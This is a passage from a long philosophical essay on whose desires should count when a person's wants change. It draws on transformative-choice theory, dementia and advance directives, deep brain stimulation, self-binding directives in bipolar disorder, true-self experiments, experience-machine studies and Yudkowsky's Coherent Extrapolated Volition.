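But people also lose desires by growing up. A man who wanted to drive trains when he was six isn't worse off at forty because he became a dentist. We could count the desires that someone removed and ignore those the person outgrew, but to tell them apart we would again need tests of a desire's history. Those tests would have to work even when a technician changed desires gradually enough to make it look like growing up.

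We also can't judge every option only by the desires a person has now. Heathwood imagines someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if she did. It would be odd to say that her usual dull dinner is better for her. Parfit imagines staying home to read *King Lear* and being glad of it all evening, although he would have been just as ready to be glad of a party if he had gone to one. If only the preferences he actually ends up with counted, whichever evening he chose would count as better than the other. Parfit therefore considers what he would prefer in each alternative and how strongly. This seems right for an evening out, but it also makes the pill seem good.

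### Choosing without knowing who will live with it

Someone who takes the pill knows what she will want afterward. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we lack this knowledge in many of life's largest decisions. Under the standard theory of rational choice, we should pick the option with the highest *expected utility*, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Randell explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (2023) why Paul thinks this method fails for such decisions.

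Some experiences teach you something you couldn't have learned without having them. You can't know what durian tastes like until you eat some, so you can't use the taste to judge beforehand how much the experience is worth to you. Other experiences change what you care about, as having a child or getting divorced may do. Then you have at least two sets of values, one before and one after, and expected utility theory has no rule for choosing which to use. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both.

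Decision theorists have a fairly good answer to the problem of not knowing what an experience will be like. Suppose seven in ten people who try durian rate it 8 and the rest rate it −4. If you have no reason to think you are unusual, its expected value for you is (0.7 × 8) − (0.3 × 4) = 4.4, even if you don't know how it tastes. Paul objects that someone who decides whether to become a parent this way replaces her own point of view with statistics about strangers. Whether or not that is a serious fault, the statistics don't help with the change in values. Someone reluctant to become a parent might learn from them that she will probably come to adore her child, but not how much her present reluctance should count against that.

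Paul proposes that we choose by whether we want to discover what the new life is like and who we would become, rather than by how good that life would be. On this view, a person can rationally have a child because she wants to find out, or decline because she doesn't.

This is attractive for a choice like trying durian, and it accurately describes how some people decide to emigrate. It helps less with the technician, because every edit that would change Ana deeply offers her a discovery, and an edit that turned her into a torturer would reveal a great deal. If she says she wants to discover only the good lives, she is back to comparing lives by their value. Whether she is curious also depends on her present values alone, so Paul's proposal seems to settle the conflict between the selves by letting the present one decide.

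Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) gives the later self more authority. Callard thinks people mostly acquire new values by working towards them gradually, not in one leap. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, though much of it still bores her. The student can't yet act on a love of music, and if she only wanted a good grade, she wouldn't be trying to acquire the new value. Callard says that she acts on *proleptic* reasons. She partly grasps why the music is worth loving, knows that her grasp is partial, and expects to understand her own reasons better once she has succeeded. Unlike the Russian, who thought of his later self as a corruption of himself, the student trusts her later self to get the value right.

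Ana's wish that composing moved her more could be an aspiration of this kind. If so, edit E2 would give her the stronger desire without the learning that was supposed to lead to it, and she might long to compose without understanding any better what is good about it. Edit F wouldn't fulfil any aspiration, because she doesn't think she is failing to see something good in the game.

But a recruit to a cult may also feel that he only dimly understands its teachings and will see their worth later. He and the music student defer to their later selves in much the same way. If only the student is right to do so, it must be because there is something in the music for her to learn. Callard can accept that explanation, but someone who thinks things are good for us only because we want them can't easily do so.

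### A person as a committee

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book published in 2019, Richard Pettigrew (2018) keeps expected utility theory and lets all of a person's selves contribute to it. He had been unsure for over a decade whether to adopt a child. He knew that a child would leave him less time for his friends and for the things he valued outside work, and that he would dislike this if his values stayed the same. But some of his friends had come to value time with a new child above time with friends, and he thought his own values might change too.

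In the book he treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. Each option leads to one or more possible states of the world, and a state includes how her values develop in it. For each state, we take the selves who exist in it, ask how much each of them values what happens, and average their answers using weights that add up to one. The value of an option is then

*V* = sum over states of *P*(state) × (*α*₁*U*₁ + *α*₂*U*₂ + …)

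where *P* is how probable the person now thinks the state is if she takes the option, *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on are the values that her successive selves put on it, and *α*₁, *α*₂ and so on are their weights.

His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. At present she rates police work 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more and will then rate police work 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay as they are. Pettigrew ignores her past selves for simplicity and gives her present self weight *α*. Conservation is then worth 5, and joining the police is worth

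3*α* + 10(1 − *α*) = 10 − 7*α*

She should join the police if *α* is below 5/7, or about 0.71, and choose conservation if it is above.

The values that earlier and later selves assign to outcomes must be on the same scale before they can be combined. Pettigrew compares combining them without a common scale to averaging the Earth's temperature with Celsius readings from one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings from the other. According to Randell, Pettigrew measures values by the gambles a person would accept. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0. If she would be equally happy with a third outcome or a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome is worth 7.5.

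Randell objects that risk can be part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineers wouldn't get the same thing from climbing a mountain on which nothing could go wrong. A teacher who stays devoted to her pupils may be proud of it partly because she could have become as jaded as her colleagues. If so, a gamble on such an experience doesn't measure only how much the person wants the outcome. The gambles also show only where an outcome falls between one self's best and worst, not whether edited Ana's best is worth as much as present Ana's.

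The method can also give different advice depending on how finely someone describes the choice. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. He always values adopting her at 2 and not adopting her at 1. But he doesn't know whether she is an introvert, and how much he would like her to be one changes with his opinion about whether she is. If the states record only whether he adopts her, adopting is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. If they also record Sophie's personality, the selves who would have disliked the personality she turns out to have lower the average, and adopting is worth 0. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe the states in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's possible selves would care about. The rule is sensible, but nobody could follow it completely for a mind that might come to care about almost anything.

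### A self who may never exist

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to have edit F. Without it she would work at composing, and with it she would play the game and love it. Present Ana rates a life of composing 6 and a life of gaming 4. These are her considered ratings, which take into account her wish about composing, not measures of how strongly she feels like doing either on a given evening. Edited Ana would rate composing 1 and gaming 9.

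Give present Ana weight *w* and edited Ana the rest. The answer depends on *w*, and also on where we let edited Ana vote.

| When edited Ana's ratings count | Composing | Gaming after edit F | Composing wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| For both lives | 6*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 5*w* | 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w* | *w* is above 0.8 |
| Only for the life in which she exists | 6 | 9 − 5*w* | *w* is above 0.6 |
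| Never | 6 | 4 | always |

If both Anas' wants count in judging both lives, composing wins only when the present Ana has more than 0.8 of the weight. That seems too demanding, because it counts the objections of a woman who will never exist to a life she won't have to live. Pettigrew's rule avoids this by counting only the wants of the selves who exist in each state, which lowers the threshold to 0.6. Composing then wins at a weight of 0.7, where it would otherwise lose.

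We could go further and give edited Ana no vote, since refusing the edit wouldn't wrong her. But sometimes it seems reckless to ignore a self who exists only if we choose a certain option. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and then she would wish she hadn't written it. If the Cheragh with higher standards has no vote because she exists only if the novel does, then the decision ignores her years of regret.

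A compromise is to count such a self's complaints but not her satisfactions, as Fehige might. Cheragh's regret would then count against the novel, but edited Ana's delight wouldn't count in favor of edit F. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, gives this some support. She has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. The danger will pass in three months. If she doesn't wait, she will come to love the child she has and won't wish that she had had a different one. Her later gladness seems a poor reason not to wait.

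But under the compromise, an ordinary person who feels lukewarm about having a child, and who would be devoted to it, could count her future sleepless nights against the idea but not her future devotion in its favour. Most of us would probably let the devotion count for something. If so, we need a way to distinguish the devoted parent she would become from edited Ana, even though both would exist only because of the choice.

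The same difficulty affects nudges, policies that steer people's choices for their own good. A common test of a nudge is whether people would approve of it after it has influenced them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worry that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. In a later paper, Pettigrew takes up this worry and looks for a better test in his method of aggregating selves, which again requires choosing how much weight to give each self.

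### Who sets the weights

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short summary of his view published by Open for Debate, Pettigrew says that the present self decides on behalf of all the others until the next self takes over. He thinks it owes something to the future selves its decisions affect, and to past selves whose sacrifices it now benefits from. He also says that this doesn't determine exactly how much weight each self should get.

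So Ana could give herself a weight of 0.9 today, calculate correctly and turn down edit F. If the technician made the edit anyway, the edited Ana could give herself the same weight tomorrow, also calculate correctly and decline to be changed back.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Pettigrew's method gives limited practical guidance because its only rational constraint on the weights given to different selves is that they sum to one. The book also discusses which weights are reasonable, and recommends giving more to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one. This helps to stop people from dropping their values as soon as some other set would be easier to satisfy. Burri tests the idea on Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although once he retires he'll want to spend it on portraits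 of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to the closer self, he should commit to the charity. But Fernanda wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later, so by the same reasoning she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better. The method permits this, but Burri objects that it permits a great many other weightings too.

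We could try to keep the present self from deciding which desires count by weighting each desire by how long the person holds it. Bostrom's *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* defends this with a thought experiment. Alice and Bob exist for two hours, and somebody paints a wall after they die. Alice wants it yellow the whole time. Bob wants it blue for the first hour and green for the second. Each colour would satisfy one desire, so if duration didn't matter, all three would be equally good. But yellow satisfies Alice completely, while blue or green satisfies Bob only by half, so treating the colours as equal would count Bob for more than Alice just because he is fickle. Bostrom instead counts the minutes each desire is held, which gives 120 for yellow and 60 each for blue and green.

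He also argues against counting only a person's most recent desire. In special relativity, which of two distant events is more recent can depend on how fast the observer is moving. If only the latest desire mattered, someone could sometimes escape her obligations by traveling in a fast enough spaceship.

Bostrom doesn't claim that duration is the only thing that matters. If it were, the result for Ana would depend on her age when she was edited, and an earlier edit would be easier to justify. Say she has wanted to compose since she was 15 and will live to 75. If the technician edits her at 30, her unedited self gets 15 of the 60 years, a weight of 0.25, and on Pettigrew's way of counting the edit is good for her. If he waits until she is 55, her unedited self gets 40 of the 60 years, a weight of about 0.67, and the same edit is bad for her.

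Giving more weight to closer selves works better against the technician. Edit F would make Ana a very different person overnight, so she can give that person little weight. But he could instead change her gradually, keeping each week's Ana very close to the last. Suppose he moves her ratings in equal small steps from 6 for composing and 4 for gaming to 1 and 9, and asks her permission before each step. At first she should refuse, because she would still be composing and would value it slightly less. A fifth of the way along, though, she would rate both lives 5, and every further step would raise her rating of gaming, which she would now be doing. By this calculation she should agree to each of those steps, however little weight she gives to the next Ana. The technician would have to act without her consent only for the first fifth, unless she still gave some weight to the person she was before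 he started.

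## Evidence from patients and experiments, 1993 to the present

Nobody can yet change a real person's wants the way the technician changes Ana's. But dementia, mania and brain implants do change what people want, and then families, doctors and sometimes judges have to decide which of the person's conflicting wants to follow. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have also run experiments on how ordinary people handle such conflicts, in themselves and in others.

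### Margo

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, wrote about a woman with Alzheimer's disease he often visited, whom he called Margo. She said she was reading mysteries, but her place in the book jumped around from day to day. She loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and at her art class she painted nearly the same picture every time. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

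In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, while her mind was still sound. In it, she asked doctors to leave any other life-threatening illness untreated if she ever developed Alzheimer's, or even to kill her as painlessly as possible. If she caught pneumonia now, antibiotics would probably cure it. Margo now has no opinion about the document, but she is enjoying herself.

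Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. Margo's *experiential interests* are in having enjoyable experiences, such as eating the sandwiches. Her *critical interests* are in whatever she thinks makes her life as a whole a success, which might include her dignity or not being a burden to her children. He argued that she still has experiential interests but can no longer form or revise an opinion about her critical ones, so her last opinion still stands. He concluded that treating the pneumonia would violate her autonomy, however happy she is, but admitted that we might have other good reasons to treat her.

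Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that many people take life a day at a time and have no overall view of it that a document could protect. She added that people who write such documents often know little about what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they find out, they can't revise what they wrote. This is the old worry about uninformed desires. The younger Margo may have wrongly imagined that dementia would make her miserable. But the present Margo isn't well informed either, since she has forgotten most of what the document was meant to protect.

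The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) challenged Dworkin's claim about what patients like Margo have lost. In her view, people can value something without grasping their lives as a whole. It may be enough that they think they would be making a mistake if they stopped caring about it. A man who can't remember breakfast might still think it important to help other people, and a carer could help him do it. If so, he has values now, and Dworkin has no reason to consider only his old ones. This seems right about many people in the earlier stages of the disease. Firlik's description doesn't show whether Margo values anything or only enjoys things, so it's unclear whether the argument applies to her.

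Judges in the Netherlands had to rule on a real directive. Dutch law lets a doctor end the life of a patient who can no longer express her will if she requested it earlier in writing and the doctor meets several other conditions, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. In 2016 a nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's. She had written that she didn't want to live in a home for people with dementia, but also that she wanted to die when she thought the time was right. Once in the home, she sometimes said that she wanted to die and at other times that things weren't that bad yet. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and relatives held her when she moved during the injection.

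A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019, and in April 2020 the Supreme Court agreed. The Supreme Court held that a doctor may act on a patient's earlier written request even if the patient can no longer confirm it, and may interpret unclear wording according to what the patient evidently meant. But the doctor must look for signs, in what the patient says and does, that her condition differs from the one she had in mind when she wrote the request.

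This falls well short of Dworkin's position. Dutch law requires the patient to be suffering unbearably as well as to have asked for euthanasia earlier. The ruling wouldn't permit euthanasia for Margo, whatever she had signed, because a doctor who found her humming over her sandwiches couldn't say that she was suffering unbearably. The Dutch case was hard because the patient made conflicting remarks in the home, and someone else had to decide which of them still expressed a wish that counted.

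### Asked while the current was off

Unlike Margo, who can't go back and reconsider, one man with Parkinson's disease could move between two states by having his deep brain stimulation switched on or off. In this treatment, implanted electrodes send current into a small area of the brain. The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported his case in a Dutch medical journal in 2004. The stimulation relieved his disability, but he became manic and ran up serious debts. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* reports that he was 62 and that medication couldn't control the mania. With the stimulation off, his mind was clear, but he was too disabled to leave his bed.

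His doctors considered him unable to give informed consent while the stimulation was on, so they asked him to choose while it was off. He chose to live in a psychiatric hospital, mobile and manic, rather than in a nursing home, lucid and bedridden.

The doctors let the man decide while he was unstimulated because they thought him competent in that state, which isn't the same as thinking him more authentic. He chose to spend most of his life stimulated. A theory that identifies the real person with the one who can deliberate clearly must therefore allow that the real person may sensibly choose to live mostly in a different state.

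The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the patient may have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated when he wasn't. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because it rests on her interpretation and not on anything he said. He may just have preferred walking to lying in bed. He may also have wanted the stimulator on whether or not he was being stimulated, and changed his mind only about whether he belonged in a hospital. If he had wanted it off while manic, the doctors would have faced a much sharper conflict, and their rule about competence would have required them to ignore his wish.

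Such a stark choice must be rare, but milder forms of the problem are not. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* reports an estimated 4% rate of hypomania, a less severe form of mania, among people receiving stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease. A systematic review, *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, also lists depression, psychosis and hypersexuality among the more common psychiatric disorders after the operation, and describes them as poorly understood.

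### People who want to overrule themselves

People with bipolar disorder often move between states many times, so they can learn what each is like before deciding which state's wishes should have authority. Some want doctors to treat them during a severe episode even if they refuse at the time, and a *self-binding directive* lets them consent to this in advance. As *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, the person draws it up with a member of the treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. The young Russian wanted much the same from his wife. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for such directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

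*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed what people with the diagnosis thought of such directives. In late 2017, a British charity emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. One question was whether it was a good idea for a care plan to apply even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder in the final sample, 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, 120 were neutral and 90 said no.

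The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 respondents gave in their own words. In this smaller group, 82% were in favour. The share is higher than among all respondents because only 31% of the neutral respondents gave a usable reason, compared with 64% of those in favour and 72% of those against. Many people gave more than one reason.

| Reason mentioned | In favour (463) | Neutral (37) | Against (65) |
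|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking is still valid when I am ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Worries about drafting the directive or carrying it out | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Threats to rights, autonomy or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

One supporter said they wanted to die only when depressed, and that they were "a different person" in that state. Another said the same suicidal plans came back in every episode and seemed each time to be their true desires. An opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another person said they enjoyed being manic and got important things done in that state, but thought no psychiatrist would believe this.

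These people knew far more about the choice than Dworkin's Margo did. Of the 565, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and about a third had been detained there. Detention hadn't turned most of them against the idea, and supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained (36% versus 25%). Dresser's complaint that people bind themselves to a future they can't picture is much weaker here.

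But only 5.61% of those on the mailing list completed the survey, counting carers, and the question began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. People are also probably less likely to complete a questionnaire about care planning during a severe episode, so the answers mostly reflect what people think of their ill selves when they are well. A poll conducted entirely during mania might produce different results, and many of the respondents would see that difference as a reason not to conduct one.

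Gergel and colleagues stress that the main reason people gave for supporting directives was impaired thinking. Some scholars have defended self-binding on other grounds, for example that a person's long-term values should outrank the ones she has when ill, even if she can still make decisions. Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once they had lost the ability to make decisions. Ana wants different things after edit F, but she reasons as well as she did before. The Russian in middle age could also manage his estates well. Someone could therefore support every directive in the survey and still think that neither Ana nor the Russian should be bound by an earlier self.

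The United Nations committee on the rights of disabled people rejects the idea of impaired capacity to decide and wants involuntary treatment abolished. It also supports the right to plan ahead. These positions are hard to reconcile when someone wants to arrange in advance for their own involuntary treatment.

### Whose true self is the good one

Respondents who spoke of their "true" wishes were judging themselves. To see how people judge others, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) told participants about strangers who had changed and asked whether the change came from the stranger's true self. They suspected the answers would depend on whether the participants approved of the change.

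The first study had 130 participants. Each read short descriptions of twelve changes in a person, four for the better, four for the worse and four neutral, such as from preferring cats to preferring dogs. The moral changes concerned behavior such as drinking, neglecting one's children and mistreating ethnic minorities, and half the participants read each one in reverse. For every change, participants said whether it came from the person's "true self", the deepest and most essential part of them, from a "surface self" learned from other people, or from neither. They also rated how true the person was now being to their deepest self. Participants saw people who became better as showing their true selves more than people who became worse.

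A second study, with 201 participants, used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. In one, an atheist became religious, and in another, a person stopped denying global warming and began to support the environment. Each group was more inclined than the other to see the true self in changes that matched its own politics. Some of the items were a little odd. For example, a greedy person becoming generous counted as a liberal change, though many conservatives presumably approve of generosity.

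Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, registered their plans in advance and repeated both studies with 803 Americans. They removed the names and genders and let participants call themselves independents. They replicated the main findings. The numbers below are partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in the answers explained by the tested difference, after setting aside variation explained by the other factors in the model.

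| Effect tested | Newman and colleagues | Lee and Feldman |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse change, when choosing a self | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Better or worse change, on the rating scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the participant's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first two effects were smaller than in the original studies but still large. Lee and Feldman had expected them to shrink because the original samples were small. The political effect was much larger than in the original study, and they had trouble reproducing some of that study's calculations, so its exact size is uncertain. They also cite two looser replications, one across cultures and one across age groups, that found similar results for moral changes.

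Newman and colleagues also tested a case very like Larry's, in which a devout Christian man believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Participants who disapproved of homosexuality were less likely to treat the attraction as part of his true self. This suggests that most of us may have sided with Mimi's wish to change, and not with Larry's, because we approved only of Mimi's and then called it real.

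The habit seems to influence other judgements too. Earlier studies found that people's moral views affect their opinions about what a person values, whether he is happy and whether he has been weak-willed. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue that a belief in a good true self explains all these effects. Someone trying to apply Watson's theory fairly, by first working out what Ana values, may therefore be influenced by their own views about games and music without noticing.

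These findings don't prove that the true self is an illusion. Perhaps Huckleberry Finn's decency is more his own than the rules he learned, and people notice it because they can recognise decency. But liberals and conservatives can't both be right about the Christian, and their disagreement comes from their morals, not from knowledge of him. If the technician asked Ana's friends which edit would bring out the real Ana, he would mostly learn which version of her they admire. Experiments can't settle whether being admirable should give a preference more authority over her life, because that is an ethical question.

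### Paying to use one's phone less

Economists can let people act against their own wants instead of asking observers. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and a few other services. The economists paid a randomly chosen group to cut down for three weeks. They also let a randomly chosen group set daily limits on their own future use, with no reward for doing so.

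The payments reduced use by nearly an hour a day, and recipients kept using their phones less for weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that using a phone today makes it more tempting tomorrow. The limits reduced use by about twenty minutes a day. This result bears more directly on conflicts between wants, because someone content with her scrolling would have no reason to restrict it in advance. People who set limits apparently expected that they would later want to scroll for longer than they now wanted themselves to.

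The economists built a model in which temptation makes an app more appealing at the moment of use than it was when the person planned her day. They estimated the strength of this temptation partly from how much people restricted themselves, then removed it from the model and recalculated phone use. By this estimate, self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or about three-quarters of an hour a day for somebody who spends two and a half hours a day on it. The same team's policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), gives the result as "about one-third", but it draws on the 2020 experiment, so it isn't an independent check.

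This is probably the best measurement we have of how often ordinary people act on wants they would rather not act on. Many people resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, though their unwillingness is milder. But the 31% is an average produced by a model, and it doesn't show that users wholeheartedly approve of the other 69% of their scrolling. Many people may never have asked themselves whether they want to be moved by the desire to scroll, and setting a time limit isn't quite the same as answering that question.

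The model also doesn't justify favoring the planner. It assumes that the plan a person makes in advance is what she really wants, and that anything she does beyond it is a mistake. One could instead model a puritanical planner who keeps interfering with somebody who enjoys her evenings, and the limits would then be the self-control problem. Infante and colleagues made a similar objection to the rational agent that economists imagine inside people. The planner does have real support here, since many people complain about their own phone use and voluntarily set limits. But if a heavy user sets a limit every morning and overrides it every night, her behavior is evidence for both interpretations.

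### Leaving a life that turns out to be simulated

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that would give them any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and philosophers have often concluded that people want more than pleasant experiences, for example to write a novel and not only feel as if they were writing one.

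de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, turned the question round. He told 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. A third of them heard nothing about their real lives, a third heard that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they want to be in touch with reality, they ought to be keen to get out. Instead, 87% of the prisoners, half of the millionaires and 46% of those who heard nothing said they would stay.

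De Brigard attributes this to *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer things as they already are. On his account, this bias makes people refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it. He defends the view again in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (De Brigard, 2025).

The results are weaker evidence for status quo bias than people sometimes suppose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* says that only 13% chose reality when they imagined being plugged in already, but that figure comes from the version in which they would wake up in prison, which people would be reluctant to do even without a bias. In the other two versions, about half would give up the only life they could remember, which is a high proportion if people cling to the status quo. Each group also had only roughly 24 students, so a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

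Dan Weijers (2014) tried to eliminate the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and must now spend the rest of his life in one of them. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Of 82 people, about 55% thought the machine would be better for him, while 16% of another group said they would enter Nozick's original machine themselves.

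In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that Weijers's machine offered far more pleasure than reality did. Someone can care about reality and still think that enough pleasure outweighs it, just as most of us would take the machine over a life of torture. So Rowland gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism is fair, but Rowland did ask participants to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

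| Who chooses, and between what | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| You, outside it (Weijers) | 16% |
| You, already in it, real life in prison (de Brigard) | 87% |
| You, already in it, real life in Monaco (de Brigard) | 50% |
| You, already in it, real life not described (de Brigard) | 46% |
| For Boris, machine much more pleasant (Weijers) | 55% |
| For Boris, equal happiness (Rowland) | 10% |

A reasonable reading is that people care about pleasure, reality and keeping what they have, and that the question's wording changes how much each counts. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that replacing the machine with a pill raised the share who would accept from 29% to 53%. Since the pill changes how people feel without cutting them off from the world, some of that shift may be a sensible response to a different offer. Guido Löhr (2018) compared philosophers with other people across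 several versions and found the philosophers only slightly more consistent and about as likely to ignore the rules of the story.

Even a unanimous result wouldn't show that reality is good for people, because everyone might want something that does them no good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more modest argument, that if many people care about something for its own sake, the best explanation is that it is valuable. This argument gets weaker with each bias that could explain the answers instead. Desire theorists have a different problem. They must decide whether to count the want a person reports when she imagines entering or the one she reports when she imagines already being inside.

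The technician faces the same difficulty with edit F. Ana's refusals, first to have the edit and later to reverse it, may come partly from attachment to whatever she already has. If so, they are somewhat weaker evidence about the two lives than they seem. He could follow Weijers and describe both lives to people with no stake in either, then ask which would be better for her. That would avoid the effect of her attachment, but judging by the true-self experiments, their answers would reflect their own opinions about how a person ought to spend her evenings.

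## From 2004: machines that act on what people would want

The technician would learn mostly about the strangers from their opinions of Ana. Anyone building a machine that could edit everybody would need a better guide. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a machine should predict what humankind would want under better conditions and act on that. He thought programmers shouldn't write their own moral principles into it, because they would get some wrong and everyone else would have to live with the result.

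The essay presents a theory of idealised preferences, like Railton's or Lewis's, except that it covers the whole human species and a very powerful machine would act on the result. The essay contains almost nothing about how to build that machine.

### The clauses

Fred wants a diamond. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B. To get from his decision to his volition, a machine needs a procedure that uses facts about Fred's mind and the world to predict what an improved Fred would choose.

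For humankind, the procedure starts with what we would wish if we "knew more", as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. It adds what we would wish if we "thought faster", which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of sticks and ropes might, after another week's thought, prefer a plan that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

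The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", adds second-order desires, or wants about what to want, to what the machine should act on. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The machine looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

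On its own, this clause would also have the machine act on Larry's wish to lose his attraction to Ted. Larry would keep the attraction only if knowing more would remove that wish.

People also change each other, so Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to work out what we would want if we "had grown up farther together", rather than what each person would conclude alone.

These changes may not lead everyone to want the same things. The machine should act only where the prediction "converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". If humankind's future depends on a choice it hasn't made yet, the machine should leave the options open.

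The last two clauses apply people's wishes to the procedure itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that a desire counts only if the person would want it to count. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself if that is what people turn out to want.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky defined some rough measures of how far to trust a prediction.

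*Spread* is how unpredictable a volition is. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know today, your volition about bananas has some spread.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. You are muddled about bananas if you wouldn't want a banana after getting one, but would complain if you didn't get one.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self. At a short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before you agreed, and at a long distance, you would find your volition incomprehensible.

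*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

The machine was also supposed to need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the predictions were too chaotic to use, the machine was supposed to stop safely rather than guess.

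Ana's two fully informed advisers recommended different lives because they had lived them in a different order, which is a case of spread. The machine should presumably leave both lives open to her and make neither edit, a more cautious result than that of the satisfaction score, which favoured editing her. Edit F is harder to classify. A muddled person will be unhappy with either option, but Ana would endorse gaming if she had the edit and composing if she didn't. Yudkowsky has no term for someone who would be pleased either way, and a technician who can edit desires could put anyone in that position.

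### Whose wishes

The machine would start with the wants of everyone alive when it begins running. Yudkowsky called programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more votes than anyone else. To test the idea, he imagined terrorists who are building such a machine and are honestly afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them to distrust their present opinions and consult the whole world, since he couldn't persuade them to consult only people like him. He thought they would give him the same advice, and concluded that he should follow it.

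In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes himself as strongly individualistic and says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did. Even so, he rejected a machine that gives each person a separate volition, because separate procedures could never agree to change the rules between them, and any mistake in those rules would be permanent. A collective procedure could still decide to leave individuals alone. Infants are another difficulty, because nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming an adult. A machine that followed only the infant's volition might produce an extremely capable infant rather than an adult.

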